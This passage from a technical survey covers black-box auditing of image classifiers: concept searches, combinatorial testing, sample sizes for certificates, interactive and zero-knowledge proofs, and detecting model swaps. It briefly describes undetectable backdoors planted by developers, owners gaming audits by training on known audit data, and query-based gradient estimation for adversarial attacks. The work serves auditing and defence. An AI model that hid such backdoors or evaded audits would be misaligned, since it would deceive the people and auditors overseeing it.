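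Checking attributes one at a time takes far fewer tests but can miss large errors. In one of Metzen and colleagues' experiments, a ViT-B/16 network trained on ImageNet classified pictures of minivans seen from behind. The table shows how often it misclassified them as snowplows.

| Change to the prompt | Classified as snowplow |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Small minivan | 0% |
| Orange minivan | 0% |
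| Snowy weather | 3% |
| Forest in the background | 0% |
| All four | 30% |

Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are more often orange than minivans and more often photographed in snowy forests, while a rear view hides the missing plough. No single cue is enough, so an auditor who adds them one by one sees almost nothing. (Redundant concepts, such as the water and reeds in the earlier example, defeat one-by-one removal for the opposite reason.)

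### Sufficient cues and flat scores

A search can also stop too early. For example, a search that keeps improving a single prompt for "dog sled" may find huskies and never test snow. UNBOX stores successful words to reduce this risk. SAIA had a similar problem with detectors that needed only one of two attributes.

Part of the reason is that the same change in logit moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. Suppose adding a sled to the picture raises a two-class classifier's logit by 3. The table shows what a customer sees if the service rounds its scores to two decimal places.

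| Score before | Score after | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.00, then 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50, then 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.9995 | 0.99, then 1.00 |

The sled has the same effect on the logit in every row, but the effect is easy to see only in the middle row. Once huskies have raised the score to 0.99, other features can barely raise it further, so the search is unlikely to find them. A search that starts from a random object may get 0.00 for every prompt, with no differences in score to guide it. An auditor can reduce both problems by starting from pictures with middling scores, and by excluding each cue once it is found and searching again.

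If the service returns only labels, the auditor has to count label changes, which takes many pictures when the effect is small. Suppose a concept makes the classifier fail on 3% of pictures, as the snowy weather above does. A sample of 16 pictures would contain no errors 61% of the time. The auditor needs about 100 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Even then, one error is hardly enough to show that the classifier relies on the concept.

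### Patterns that people cannot see

A classifier can also respond to patterns that no natural image shows. An adversarial example is an image with pixel changes too small for people to notice that make the classifier get it wrong. Researchers have long disagreed about what the classifier responds to in these images.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features*, attributed these errors to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the class well but which tiny changes can reverse and people can't interpret. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated their main experiment on medical images:

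1. They train a network and take the training images that it classifies correctly.
2. For each image they choose a class at random and change the pixels slightly until the network outputs that class.
3. They give the image the new class as its label. To a specialist, the picture looks unchanged and mislabelled.
4. They train a second network on these images only, then test it on ordinary images with the correct labels.

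The visible content of the new training images has no systematic relation to their labels, so if the second network does better than guessing, it must have learned from the tiny changes. The second network did better than guessing on all five collections that Mouton and colleagues tried. Its accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 59% on one collection where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on a pneumonia collection where guessing gives 50%. The images measured only 32 by 32 pixels, and all the networks had the same architecture, so the size of the effect may differ in clinical systems.

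Critics have mostly disputed how widely this explanation applies. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that come from aberrations in the classifier rather than from any property of the data. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), reviewing the published responses to Ilyas and colleagues, reports that even initially sceptical groups replicated the findings. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that a feature should count as truly useful only if it stays useful when networks learn in other ways, and that non-robust features mostly do not. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) divides adversarial examples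 into those that use non-robust features and those that are "adversarial bugs".

There is now good evidence for predictive patterns that people can't see. It is still unclear how many adversarial examples they explain, and whether they are properties of the world or of one way of training networks. The distinction between a bug and a non-robust feature matters to an auditor because a bug that only an artificial pattern triggers does no harm until someone creates that pattern, whereas a non-robust feature can affect ordinary photographs.

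*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such effects in the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet by comparing ordinary networks with networks trained to resist small pixel changes. With moderate versions of this training, the resistant network was right and the ordinary one wrong on between 4.3% and 5.0% of the images. When Zhang and colleagues removed the finest detail from these images, the ordinary ResNet-50 classified 31.8% of them correctly.

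Some of that recovery would happen anyway. The selected images all started out misclassified, so any change to them could only raise the accuracy. Stronger evidence comes from the 10% of images that only the ordinary network had classified correctly, where a somewhat stronger filter reduced its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%. (This group has the reverse bias, since its accuracy could only fall, but a fall of this size is hard to explain by selection alone.)

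The patterns also seem to depend on the rest of the image. When Zhang and colleagues moved the fine detail of a misclassified image onto another image, the second image received the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. A search for a reusable "texture concept" would therefore probably fail even if someone had named the texture.

An auditor can still test how much a classifier relies on fine detail overall by blurring that detail in real photographs and counting how many labels change. This requires no concept names, image generator or access to the classifier's internals. The test wouldn't identify the specific patterns, and blurring also affects fur and feathers, which people do recognise. But it would show that a list of named concepts leaves out part of what the classifier uses.

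### Findings that come from the generator

A search can also report that a classifier relies on a feature when it doesn't. In Le Coz and colleagues' pictures, some dogs on the beach wore sunglasses and some dogs in the rain appeared with an umbrella, although the prompts mentioned neither. If the umbrella causes an error, the audit will attribute it to the rain. Nearly all the pictures of a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night were cartoons, but replacing rain with snow produced realistic pictures. The CLIP filter didn't remove the cartoons, presumably because a cartoon of a green dog in the rain still fits the prompt.

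Traces can be harder to see than an umbrella. In the melanoma audit, a colour shift from the diffusion model's starting noise was enough to change the classifier's logits. Comparing two groups of generated images largely removes the effect of a trace that all the images share, but not the effect of one that appears with only one concept, like the sunshine in the earlier beach example.

False findings can outnumber true ones because most concepts have no effect. Suppose a search tests 1,000 concepts, of which 20 matter, and has a 0.24 probability of finding each one that does. It will find about five. If generator traces make just 2% of the other 980 concepts appear to have an effect, the report will also contain about 20 false findings, so about four in five entries will be wrong.

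The generated picture may also fail to show the object, in which case the classifier is right to reject it. Metzen and colleagues checked for this by sending the same pictures to several classifiers. For pictures meant to show small orange minivans in snowy forests, the older network VGG16 output "snowplow" 25% of the time, and the newer ConvNeXt-B did so only 1% of the time. Since ConvNeXt-B recognised the minivans, most of the pictures must have shown them.

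They also collected 16 real photographs matching the description. VGG16 misclassified eight of them as snowplows, and ConvNeXt-B misclassified six. This confirmed the finding for VGG16. An auditor who had used only generated pictures would have concluded that ConvNeXt-B hardly makes this error, so the search probably missed the feature in that classifier. The sample is small, though, and CLIP and a person selected the photographs.

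### Covering the combinations systematically

A search guided by scores favors concepts similar to those that scored well earlier. An auditor can instead list attributes in advance and work through the list, so that they know what has been tested. This helps with combinations that nobody would think of trying, but not with unlisted attributes or things the generator can't draw.

A search that relies on the generator for variety can miss rare combinations of features. Metzen and colleagues generated 40,000 pictures from the prompt "An image of a car." and used CLIP to sort them by colour, background and body type. At least one of the 100 combinations made up less than 0.01% of the pictures. When the prompts named each combination equally often, every combination made up at least 0.5%.

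When there are too many combinations to draw, PromptAttack uses combinatorial testing, a technique from software engineering. The idea is to choose a small set of tests in which every pair or every triple of values occurs at least once. For three attributes with two values each, there are eight combinations, but four pictures cover all pairs:

| Picture | Background | Weather | View |
|---|---|---|---|
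| 1 | Lake | Sunny | Front |
| 2 | Lake | Cloudy | Rear |
| 3 | Forest | Sunny | Rear |
| 4 | Forest | Cloudy | Front |

Any error caused by two of these values together will affect at least one picture, but the search will miss an error that occurs only for a rear view at a sunny lake, because no picture combines those three values.

For minivans, Metzen and colleagues listed values for viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. They tested 1,230 of them, enough to include every triple of values, with 16 pictures each. The median score over the 16 pictures determined the ranking, so that a few badly drawn pictures would not distort it. (With a service that returns only labels, the median would hide any error that affects fewer than half the pictures, and an auditor should count errors instead.)

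Besides the snowplows, this search found that ViT-L/32, a larger transformer, classified 24% of minivans as pickups when the prompt specified a front view in sunny weather with people in the background. ResNet50 classified 17% of large green minivans as police vans when the prompt specified a lightning storm and a house behind the minivan. A similar search on pictures of people found a much more serious error. One network trained on a larger version of ImageNet classified up to 25% of pictures of old African men with long hair as "ape", although it made no such errors with a neutral prompt.

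The guarantee covers only triples of values. The search can still miss an error that requires four or five particular values, since it tests only 6.6% of the full combinations. Metzen and colleagues found that explaining most of the variation in the snowplow scores takes at least three attributes, which is the most the guarantee covers.

Le Coz and colleagues compared strategies for choosing which combinations to test. They first measured the dog classifier's accuracy on all 1,032 combinations, which took about 200 hours, and then compared how quickly each strategy found the worst ones. They found combinatorial testing "not much better than random selection". A genetic algorithm did much better, and Bayesian optimisation did best. After each test, Bayesian optimisation updates a simple model that predicts accuracy from the attributes, and uses the predictions to choose the next combination.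 It found the worst 10% of combinations after testing about 40% of the total according to the paper's text, or about 300 combinations (29%) according to a figure caption.

Le Coz and colleagues' claim that 61 combinations were enough to cover all triples is doubtful. The eight colours and the valid pairs of location and weather alone form more than 170 triples, and each test covers only one of these. The 61 tests could have covered all pairs at most, so this run doesn't show how well full coverage of triples would have worked.

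The two strategies also suit different errors. The prediction model that Le Coz and colleagues chose adds up a separate contribution from each attribute, so it works well if, say, night and unusual colours each make dogs harder to recognise. It would have learned little from the minivans, where changing one attribute at a time had almost no effect. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that a guided search may miss a combination that is difficult for a different reason from the others. A sensible compromise would be to cover all pairs or triples first and use the results to guide the remaining tests.

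Other work since then starts from existing photographs. HiBug2 tags every image in a labelled validation set and looks for combinations of tags on which the classifier has low accuracy. It avoids most of the computation by dropping a combination, and all more specific ones, as soon as fewer than ten images match. With this and other shortcuts, it searched combinations of four attributes about 510 times faster than simple enumeration. It reported 499 low-accuracy combinations for CLIP on five kinds of bear.

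The shortcut excludes the rare combinations that PromptAttack was built to reach. Small groups also produce false findings. HiBug2 reports a combination if its accuracy is at least 20 percentage points below the overall accuracy. If a classifier is right 78% of the time, about 5% of ten-image groups with no real weakness would fall that low by chance.

Chen and colleagues look beyond the available images by replacing one tag in a weak combination with a similar one, or by asking a language model to predict more weak combinations. A ResNet18's accuracy was 7.6% lower than overall on combinations from the first method and 18.4% lower on those from the second. The language model did better in this test even though it had no information about the classifier, which suggests that some errors are common enough to guess. *GH-ESD* (2025), which is for models that locate or outline objects, also starts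 with hypotheses and then checks them against image regions.

No coverage plan protects an auditor from a developer who deliberately hides a feature. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can alter a classifier so that no efficient test using only queries detects the change.

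## What can a black-box audit certify?

Because a developer can hide a feature in this way, no black-box audit can certify that a classifier relies on no spurious feature. An audit can still support narrower statements. The table lists four statements about a waterbird classifier, from easiest to hardest to support.

| Statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Adding water changes the waterbird score | Edited pairs whose scores differ, a check of the edits, and null classifiers for comparison |
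| Adding water raises the score by 0.21 on average in pictures of a stated kind | A random sample of such pairs |
| None of 100 listed concepts changes the score by more than 0.1 in more than 1% of such pictures | Several hundred random pairs per concept, all without such a change |
| No concept changes the score | The classifier's output for every possible image |

A single edited pair is not enough even for the first statement, because the edit may have changed more than the water.

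An average effect belongs to a particular distribution of pictures, so the auditor has to state the distribution and sample from it at random. Let $\bar{E}$ be the average effect in $n$ random pairs and $\mu$ the average over the whole distribution. Every effect lies between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the two averages differ by more than $t$:

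$$\Pr\left(|\bar{E} - \mu| > t\right) \le 2e^{-nt^2/2}$$

For $t = 0.05$ and a 5% chance of error, the auditor needs 2,952 pairs. If the effects have a standard deviation of 0.2, the usual normal approximation gives about 62 pairs for the same precision. This approximation is risky when rare pictures have very large effects, because a small sample may contain none of them.

An absence claim needs a tolerance, since almost any edit moves the score a little. Suppose a pair counts as a failure if its scores differ by more than 0.1 or, when the service returns only labels, if its labels differ. The auditor can then put an upper bound on the failure rate. A concept that shifts every score by 0.09 would pass, so the certificate should include the tolerance.

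The last statement in the table covers every property that an image could have. One counterexample refutes it, but no number of clean results can establish it, because a classifier that relies on something the auditor never tested could have given the same answers. The two-world bound makes this precise. An auditor can get somewhat closer to a general guarantee by making a claim about the error rate instead of concepts. If a classifier labels all 2,995 photographs in a random sample correctly, its error rate on such photographs is probably below 0.1%, whatever it relies on. But a feature that appears in one photograph in 10,000 could still cause an error every time it appears.

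### How many clean images are enough?

Suppose a test image (or an edited pair) produces a failure with probability $e$. The probability that $n$ independent images all come out clean is $(1-e)^n$. With a failure rate of 1%, a hundred images are all clean 37% of the time, so a hundred clean images prove little. The auditor needs an $n$ for which such luck is rare, with a probability of at most $\delta$:

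$$(1-e)^n \le \delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-e)}$$

At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more takes 299 clean images, and ruling out 0.1% or more takes 2,995. The number of images needed is approximately $3/e$, where $e$ is the failure rate to be ruled out.

The 95% confidence level means that if a classifier's true failure rate is 1% or more, the audit passes it at most 5% of the time. The probability that a classifier that passes has a true failure rate below 1% also depends on how common bad classifiers are.

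Good classifiers sometimes fail this test. One with a failure rate of 0.1% gets through 299 images without a failure only 74% of the time. An auditor who wants to allow one failure can plan for 473 images from the start. Planning for 299 and adding 174 after a failure is more lenient, because it gives the classifier a second chance to pass. A classifier with a failure rate of 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time.

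With 100 concepts, the number of images needed per concept depends on what the auditor does when some concepts fail. If the auditor issues a certificate only when all 100 are clean, 299 images per concept are enough. A false certificate would require a concept with a failure rate of at least 1% to come out clean, which happens at most 5% of the time. But this auditor would hardly ever issue a certificate, because even if every concept had a failure rate of only 0.1%, at least one of the 29,900 images would almost certainly fail.

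A more useful certificate lists which concepts passed and which didn't. Each bad concept could then be wrongly listed as passing, so the auditor divides the 5% equally among the concepts, allowing 0.05% for each. With $\delta = 0.0005$ and $e = 1\%$, the formula gives 757 images per concept, or 75,700 in total. If each is an edited pair, the generator has to produce 151,400 images. At the speed Le Coz and colleagues reported for usable dog images, this would take about 25 days on one graphics processor.

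Testing 299 images with a randomly chosen concept in each would require far fewer images, but it would put an upper bound only on the average failure rate across the list of concepts. If one of 100 concepts caused a failure every time and the other 99 never did, the average would still be 1%.

Even so, a clean result takes fewer images than other measurements. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, give the same calculation for a run without failures, where the number of images grows in proportion to $1/e$. For failure rates further from 0% and 100%, they prove that the number must grow with the square of the precision. Telling a failure rate of 30% from one of 31% takes about 23,000 images if the auditor accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction.

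### Drawing the images after the search

These calculations assume that the auditor fixed the claim before drawing the images. In a concept search, the auditor instead chooses the claim in response to the classifier's outputs, so there are several chances to get a misleading result by luck, as with SAIA's repeated attempts. If water causes failures in 1% of pictures and an auditor tries ten phrasings, such as "lake" and "pond", with 299 pictures each, at least one phrasing will produce no failures about 40% of the time.

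The remedy is to treat the search as preparation for a separate test. After the search, the auditor writes down the concepts, prompts, editing method and tolerance, and only then draws new pictures for the test. Any rule for discarding badly drawn pictures must also be written down beforehand and must not use the classifier's scores. Otherwise the auditor could discard the pictures that caused failures.

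A reader of the certificate may still suspect that the auditor chose a favourable set of pictures. Couteau and colleagues suggest taking the generator's random numbers from a public value that nobody can predict or control, such as a future lottery draw. The owner and the auditor fix the classifier, the generator and the rules before the draw. Afterwards, anyone with the same generator can recreate the pictures.

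### From generated pictures to real ones

A clean result on generated pictures applies to the distribution from which the generator draws them. To carry it over to real use, the auditor has to add the total variation distance $\tau$ between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of images:

$$e_{\text{real}} \le e_{\text{generated}} + \tau$$

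If the failure rate is below 1% on generated pictures and $\tau$ is 5%, the rate in real use could be as high as 6%. Couteau and colleagues point out that their method does not bound $\tau$ and that bounding it may itself take many samples.

For images, $\tau$ is probably close to its maximum of 1. If a detector flags a share $a$ of the images from one source and a share $b$ of those from another, then $\tau$ is at least $a - b$. In *FARE*, Yao and Juarez (2026) built a detector that learns to recognise the output of one image generator. It flagged about 99% of images from generators of other families, but only 1% of images from the generator it had learned. For two generators that it separates this well, $\tau$ is at least 0.98, so a certificate for images from one guarantees nothing about images from the other. Detectors may separate generated images from photographs just as easily.

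The failure rates may differ by less than 98 percentage points, because the detector looks for faint traces of the generator that may not affect the classifier. But the formula has to allow for the worst case, so it can't provide a useful guarantee here. An auditor can instead run the test on a random sample of real photographs and edit the concept in each. The originals then come from real use, although the edited versions don't.

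Claims about rare groups are even more sensitive. If a group makes up a share $\beta$ of the generated pictures, its failure rate in real use can differ from its rate on those pictures by up to $2\tau/(\beta-\tau)$. With a share $\beta$ of 5% and a distance $\tau$ of 1%, the difference can reach 50 percentage points.

### Letting the owner do most of the work

Couteau and colleagues mainly study interactive proofs, in which a model's owner supplies the evidence for a claim and an auditor who doesn't trust the owner checks a small part of it. This could suit image audits, since many auditors can't afford to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of images.

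Suppose the owner of the waterbird classifier claims that replacing a forest with a lake changes the label in 10% of pictures. The auditor wants to accept the claim if it is within 1 percentage point of the truth and to reject it if it is off by more than 5. The gap $g$ between these limits is 4 points. With the constants from the paper's proof, a simple version works like this:

1. The owner and the auditor fix the classifier, the generator and the rule for counting a changed label. A lottery draw then determines 18,445 pairs of pictures.
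2. The owner runs the classifier on all of them and reports for each pair whether the label changed.
3. The auditor rejects the claim if the reported rate differs from 10% by more than 3 points.
4. The auditor picks 299 pairs at random, queries the classifier and rejects the claim if any answer contradicts the report.

With 18,445 pairs, the rate in the sample is within 1 point of the true rate at least 95% of the time. When it is, and the claim is off by more than 5 points, the sample rate differs from the claim by more than 4 points. The rate in a report that passes step 3 differs from the claim by at most 3 points, so more than 1% of the report's entries must be false. The chance that 299 random checks find no false entry is at most 5%, by the same formula as for clean images. The auditor therefore accepts a claim that is off by more than 5 points at most 10% of the time, after evaluating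 299 pairs instead of 18,445.

In general, the owner's work grows with $1/g^2$ and the auditor's with $1/g$, and Couteau and colleagues prove that neither can be reduced much further. Other auditors can check the same report, and the same pictures can serve several claims. If the parties fix 100 criteria before the draw, 41,471 pairs are enough for all of them. With photographs from real use, the auditor still needs fewer evaluations but has to collect about as many photographs as it would without the owner's help.

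The auditor can repeat the owner's evaluations through the ordinary service, without access to weights or gradients, but both parties need to run the generator on random numbers of their choice. Couteau and colleagues call this "gray-box" sampling, but the term refers to the generator, and the classifier can remain a black box. If the rule depends on human judgement, such as whether an edit really shows a lake, the two parties may honestly disagree. Disagreement on 1% of the pairs would shrink the usable gap from 4 points to 2, and disagreement on 2% would remove the guarantee.

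The certificate also describes an average. Couteau and colleagues include robustness among their applications, using a generator that produces an image and an altered version of it. They note that the result gives the share of altered images on which the prediction changes, but doesn't guarantee that the prediction stays the same under every permitted alteration.

### When a valid proof supports a false claim

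The auditor in this example has to assume that the owner used the same classifier throughout. Cryptography can enforce this even if the owner keeps the classifier secret. A commitment is a short string that fixes a classifier without revealing it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner can then prove to the auditor that the committed classifier has some property, such as 95% accuracy on a set of images, without revealing anything else about it.

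Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, define what such a scheme should guarantee:

- Completeness: a model that has the property passes, except with a small probability.
- Binding: the owner can't change the model after committing to it.
- Zero knowledge: the auditor learns nothing about the model except that it has the property.
- Relaxed soundness: a model that clearly lacks the property fails with high probability.

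The last guarantee is "relaxed" because a finite sample can't separate a model just above the limit from one just below it.

Earlier schemes proved a property of the model on a particular set of audit data. Luck and colleagues show that such a proof can be worthless if the owner knows the data before committing to a model. In one demonstration, a model was more than 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on new data from the same distribution. The proof of its accuracy on the audit data was valid, but the assumption that those data were independent of the model was false. The researchers found that six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable, often because the scheme allows public datasets or doesn't specify when the owner sees the data. Most of their experiments used decision trees on tables of personal data, with only preliminary tests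 on neural networks.

Their remedy requires the owner to commit to a model before the auditor draws the data, and to prove the result afterwards. Suppose the limit for the error rate is 5%, and the auditor passes models with an error rate of up to 7% on 10,000 fresh images. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less then fails with a probability of at most 0.001, and a model above 9% passes with a probability of at most 0.001. Halving the margins of 2 percentage points on either side of 7% would take 40,000 images.

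The same problem can arise in an audit without cryptography. If an auditor tests every service with the same published prompts and pictures, developers can train on them. Keeping the pictures secret helps only once, because the service receives all of them as queries. So the pictures have to be newer than both the auditor's hypothesis and the developer's model.

### Certifying edits that nobody ran

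Random sampling always leaves some room for failures. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, describe a certificate that covers every permitted edit within a limit, including those that nobody has tried. The price is an assumption about what kind of model the classifier could be. Their procedure works by elimination:

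1. The auditor starts with all candidate models that fit the existing data.
2. The auditor looks for the smallest permitted edit for which two remaining candidates predict different outputs.
3. The auditor makes this edit, queries the network and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong output.
4. The procedure stops when no permitted edit up to a chosen size separates the remaining candidates.

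If the true model was among the original candidates, it remains at the end. Every other remaining candidate matches it on all permitted edits up to that size, so any of them predicts the network's output on those edits to within a small tolerance.

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this on images of three handwritten digits. The first digit determines which of the other two counts, and the label is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the available images, high digits were reddish and low ones greenish, so a network could have learned to use either shape or colour. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on similar test images. But when a single digit was edited, the networks disagreed with the shape-based label 26% of the time.

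The procedure then audited 18 networks on ten images each. For edits up to a medium size, it needed 13.6 edits per image on average. Across all settings, the true model was among the candidates in 1,728 runs. Khanzadeh and colleagues checked every permitted edit in these runs and found that all the certificates were correct.

A certificate can be void when the true model is missing from the candidates. Three of the networks had an internal route that no candidate included. Their certificates for edits to the image were still correct, but when the permitted interventions also included setting a value inside the network, 97% of the runs with the largest limit ended in a void certificate. The procedure did not reveal this because it tests only where the candidates disagree, and they all made the same wrong prediction. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of the void certificates.

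Outside auditors can edit only images, and these three networks caused no trouble with image edits. But certificates for image edits can also be void. For about 4% of the other networks' images, the true model was not among the candidates, and 12% of the certificates in these cases were wrong.

The difficulty with an ordinary image classifier is writing down the candidates. Suppose an auditor assumes that ten concepts each add a fixed amount to the logit. Eleven noise-free queries then determine the logit for all 1,024 combinations of the concepts. If water and reeds can replace each other, as in the earlier example, the assumption and some of the predictions are false. The auditor can test the assumption by drawing combinations at random and comparing the predictions with the real outputs. If the predictions are wrong for 1% of combinations, about 300 queries give a 95% chance of finding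 an error. Khanzadeh and colleagues could describe their candidates precisely because each digit had its own small subnetwork ending in a single unit. Nobody knows how to write a comparable list for a network like ResNet50.

### Certificates for a range of semantic changes

Researchers have also tried to prove that a classifier's label stays the same while a generator gradually changes an image. If $z$ is the image's latent vector, moving $z$ along a path in one direction might close a person's eyes or add rain. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee for such a path. A deterministic guarantee covers every point on the path, and a probabilistic one gives an upper bound on the share of points at which the output is wrong. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) extends the approach to changes in weather,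 style and facial expression, and connects it to existing verification tools.

Deterministic verification tracks the range of values each neuron can take as the image changes, so it needs the weights of both the generator and the classifier, which an outside auditor doesn't have.

Randomised smoothing needs only labels. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) uses it in a generator's latent space, where it adds random noise to the latent vector, and in a space of named concepts, where it switches concepts on and off at random. Suppose an auditor adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the latent vector of a mallard picture and draws 299 versions. If the classifier labels all of them "waterbird", the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 99% of such versions get this label. A known theorem then gives a radius:

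$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.33\,\sigma$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For every latent vector closer than $r$ to the original, "waterbird" remains the most common label among its noisy versions.

This certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which takes a majority vote over noisy versions. The commercial service labels a single picture, and that label can still be wrong inside the radius. A developer could deploy the smoothed classifier instead, but each customer query would require many evaluations. The radius is also hard to interpret, because a distance in latent space doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of rain or a fixed change in the bird.

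Any certificate of this kind also depends on the generator changing only what it is supposed to change. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests certificates for CLIP on image sequences, such as one in which a samosa gradually turns from triangular to round. It describes building fully controlled sequences as a remaining challenge.

### Is the deployed model the one that passed?

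A provider could pass an audit and then switch to a cheaper model. Yao and Juarez designed FARE to catch such a switch in image generators. During certification, the auditor collects 100,000 images from the approved generator and trains a network to recognise the traces the generator leaves in them. The auditor uses another 10,000 to set the threshold for false alarms, and later checks images from the public service against this threshold. The table shows how often a single image revealed the switch when the false-alarm rate was 1%.

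| What the provider changed | Detected |
|---|---|
| Generator from another family | 99% |
| StyleGAN with a different training configuration | 96% |
| Different version of Stable Diffusion | 93% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 10 denoising steps instead of 20 | 81% |

Small changes to the same model are the hardest to detect, and a stricter threshold makes detection harder. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an auditor could detect a different version of Stable Diffusion only 62% of the time from one image, but 98% of the time by averaging over five. Yao and Juarez did not test whether using several images helps as much with changes to the same model. They also assume that the provider shows the auditor the real generator during certification, and they claim no cryptographic guarantee.

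An auditor learns much less from each answer when testing a classifier than when testing an image generator, because a classifier returns a few scores instead of a whole picture. But the auditor can send the same picture twice and compare the answers to check whether the network has changed. If the service is deterministic and doesn't round its scores, a retrained network will almost certainly give a slightly different score for the first picture the auditor repeats. If the service returns only labels, the auditor needs 299 pictures for a 95% chance of detecting a switch that changes 1% of labels.

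A provider who expects this comparison could store the answers to the audit pictures and return them when the auditor sends the pictures again. New pictures avoid this but have no earlier answers to compare against, so the auditor has to repeat the statistical test. The comparison also can't distinguish a harmless update from a harmful one. Couteau and colleagues treat any change to the model as a new claim that needs a new certificate.

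Luck and colleagues describe a stronger solution, in which the provider commits to a model and attaches a zero-knowledge proof to every answer, showing that the committed model produced it. The customer then doesn't have to trust the provider on this point, but the provider has to cooperate and pay for the proofs.

### A sample certificate

Suppose an auditor has searched for features of an imaginary bird classifier and then tested the results on fresh pictures. The service returns scores, and the owner has made no cryptographic commitment. A certificate could read:

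> This certificate concerns the "waterbird" score that version 3.2 of the service returned to the auditor between 1 and 5 October 2026. The results apply to pictures that the generator named in Annex A draws from the prompts in Annex B. The auditor kept a pair only if a separate detector confirmed the intended edit, and fixed the prompts, concepts, tolerance and filter before the lottery draw that determined the random numbers. Replacing a forest background with a lake raised the score by an average of 0.21 in 2,952 pairs. With 95% confidence, the average for all such pairs is between 0.16 and 0.26. The edit also made many pictures brighter, and the auditor did not separate the two effects. The auditor tested 100 other concepts on 757 pairs each, after the same procedure had found each concept in a positive control. For the 96 concepts in Annex C, no pair differed in score by more than 0.1.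 With 95% confidence for all 96 concepts together, such differences occur in fewer than 1% of pairs for each concept. Annex D lists the four concepts that failed. The two 95% confidence claims are both true with at least 90% confidence. The auditor did not test other concepts, combinations of concepts or real photographs, and the results do not identify any internal feature of the classifier. The auditor could not verify that customers receive answers from the same model, and the certificate expires when the provider changes the model.

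## When does an auditor need more than queries?

The auditor in this example could remove some of the certificate's limits by sending more pictures, such as pictures of real birds. But no number of pictures would show which internal features the network has, or rule out a feature the developer deliberately hid. Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that serious audits need deeper access for reasons like these. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that queries are the one kind of access every audit needs.

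### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues discuss AI systems in general. Most of their arguments apply to image classifiers, but some apply mainly to language models.

| Argument | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can query every input, so rare failures escape | Yes | Yes |
| The choice of inputs can mislead, and developers can adapt to known tests | Yes | Yes |
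| Queries do not show which part of a system causes a fault | If the service combines several models | Yes, for example with filters on prompts and answers |
| Explanations based on queries are unreliable | Partly | Yes, including a model's own account of its answers |
| Queries reveal faults but give little help in repairing them | Yes | Yes |
| Gradients make attacks stronger | Yes, most clearly | Less directly |
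| Hidden layers can show whether a model represents a concept | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning can bring out dormant abilities | Hardly | Yes |
| Data and documents help to trace faults to their causes | Yes | Yes |

Many image services combine several models. One model might find a face and crop the picture, and another might estimate the person's age. If a hat changes the estimate, an outside auditor can't tell whether the hat affected the cropping or the age model, but the developer can check the cropped picture.

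The argument about attacks is strongest for images. An attacker who wants to change a label needs to know how each of the roughly 150,000 numbers in the picture affects the score. With access to the network, one calculation gives all of these slopes. Without it, the attacker can change one number at a time by a small amount $h$ and estimate the slope from two scores:

$$\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f_k(x + h e_i) - f_k(x)}{h}$$

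Here $e_i$ is a picture that is 1 at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. This estimate takes about 150,000 queries per attack step. Attackers can use fewer queries by changing many numbers at once, which makes the estimate noisier, or by building the attack on a public model and hoping that it also works on the target. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of white-box ones. Gradients are harder to use in language models because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount.

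Stronger attacks matter most when the auditor wants to claim that a classifier resists them, because a weak attack that fails proves little. They are less useful for finding concepts, since the pixel changes usually have no name. Attackers can also change a hidden layer's activations rather than the pixels. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which vision models that resisted such attacks also resisted attacks on the input. A successful attack on the activations is harder to interpret, because there may be no image that produces them.

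Casper and colleagues' best example of an absence claim is the claim that a language model does not adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for signs that it does. Access to activations lets the auditor train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from a hidden layer whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no probe can do this, the model is unlikely to treat the two groups differently.

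The same test could work for waterbirds. The auditor would record a layer's activations for birds on water and on land, and train a probe to tell the backgrounds apart. If all information passes through that layer and the layer contains nothing about the background, the score cannot depend on the background in such pictures. But one failed probe doesn't establish that the layer contains nothing about the background, because a different kind of probe, or one trained on more pictures, might succeed. The test will probably clear few classifiers, since a network trained on photographs is likely to retain some trace of water whether or not it uses that information. The auditor would then have to alter the activations to see if the score changes.

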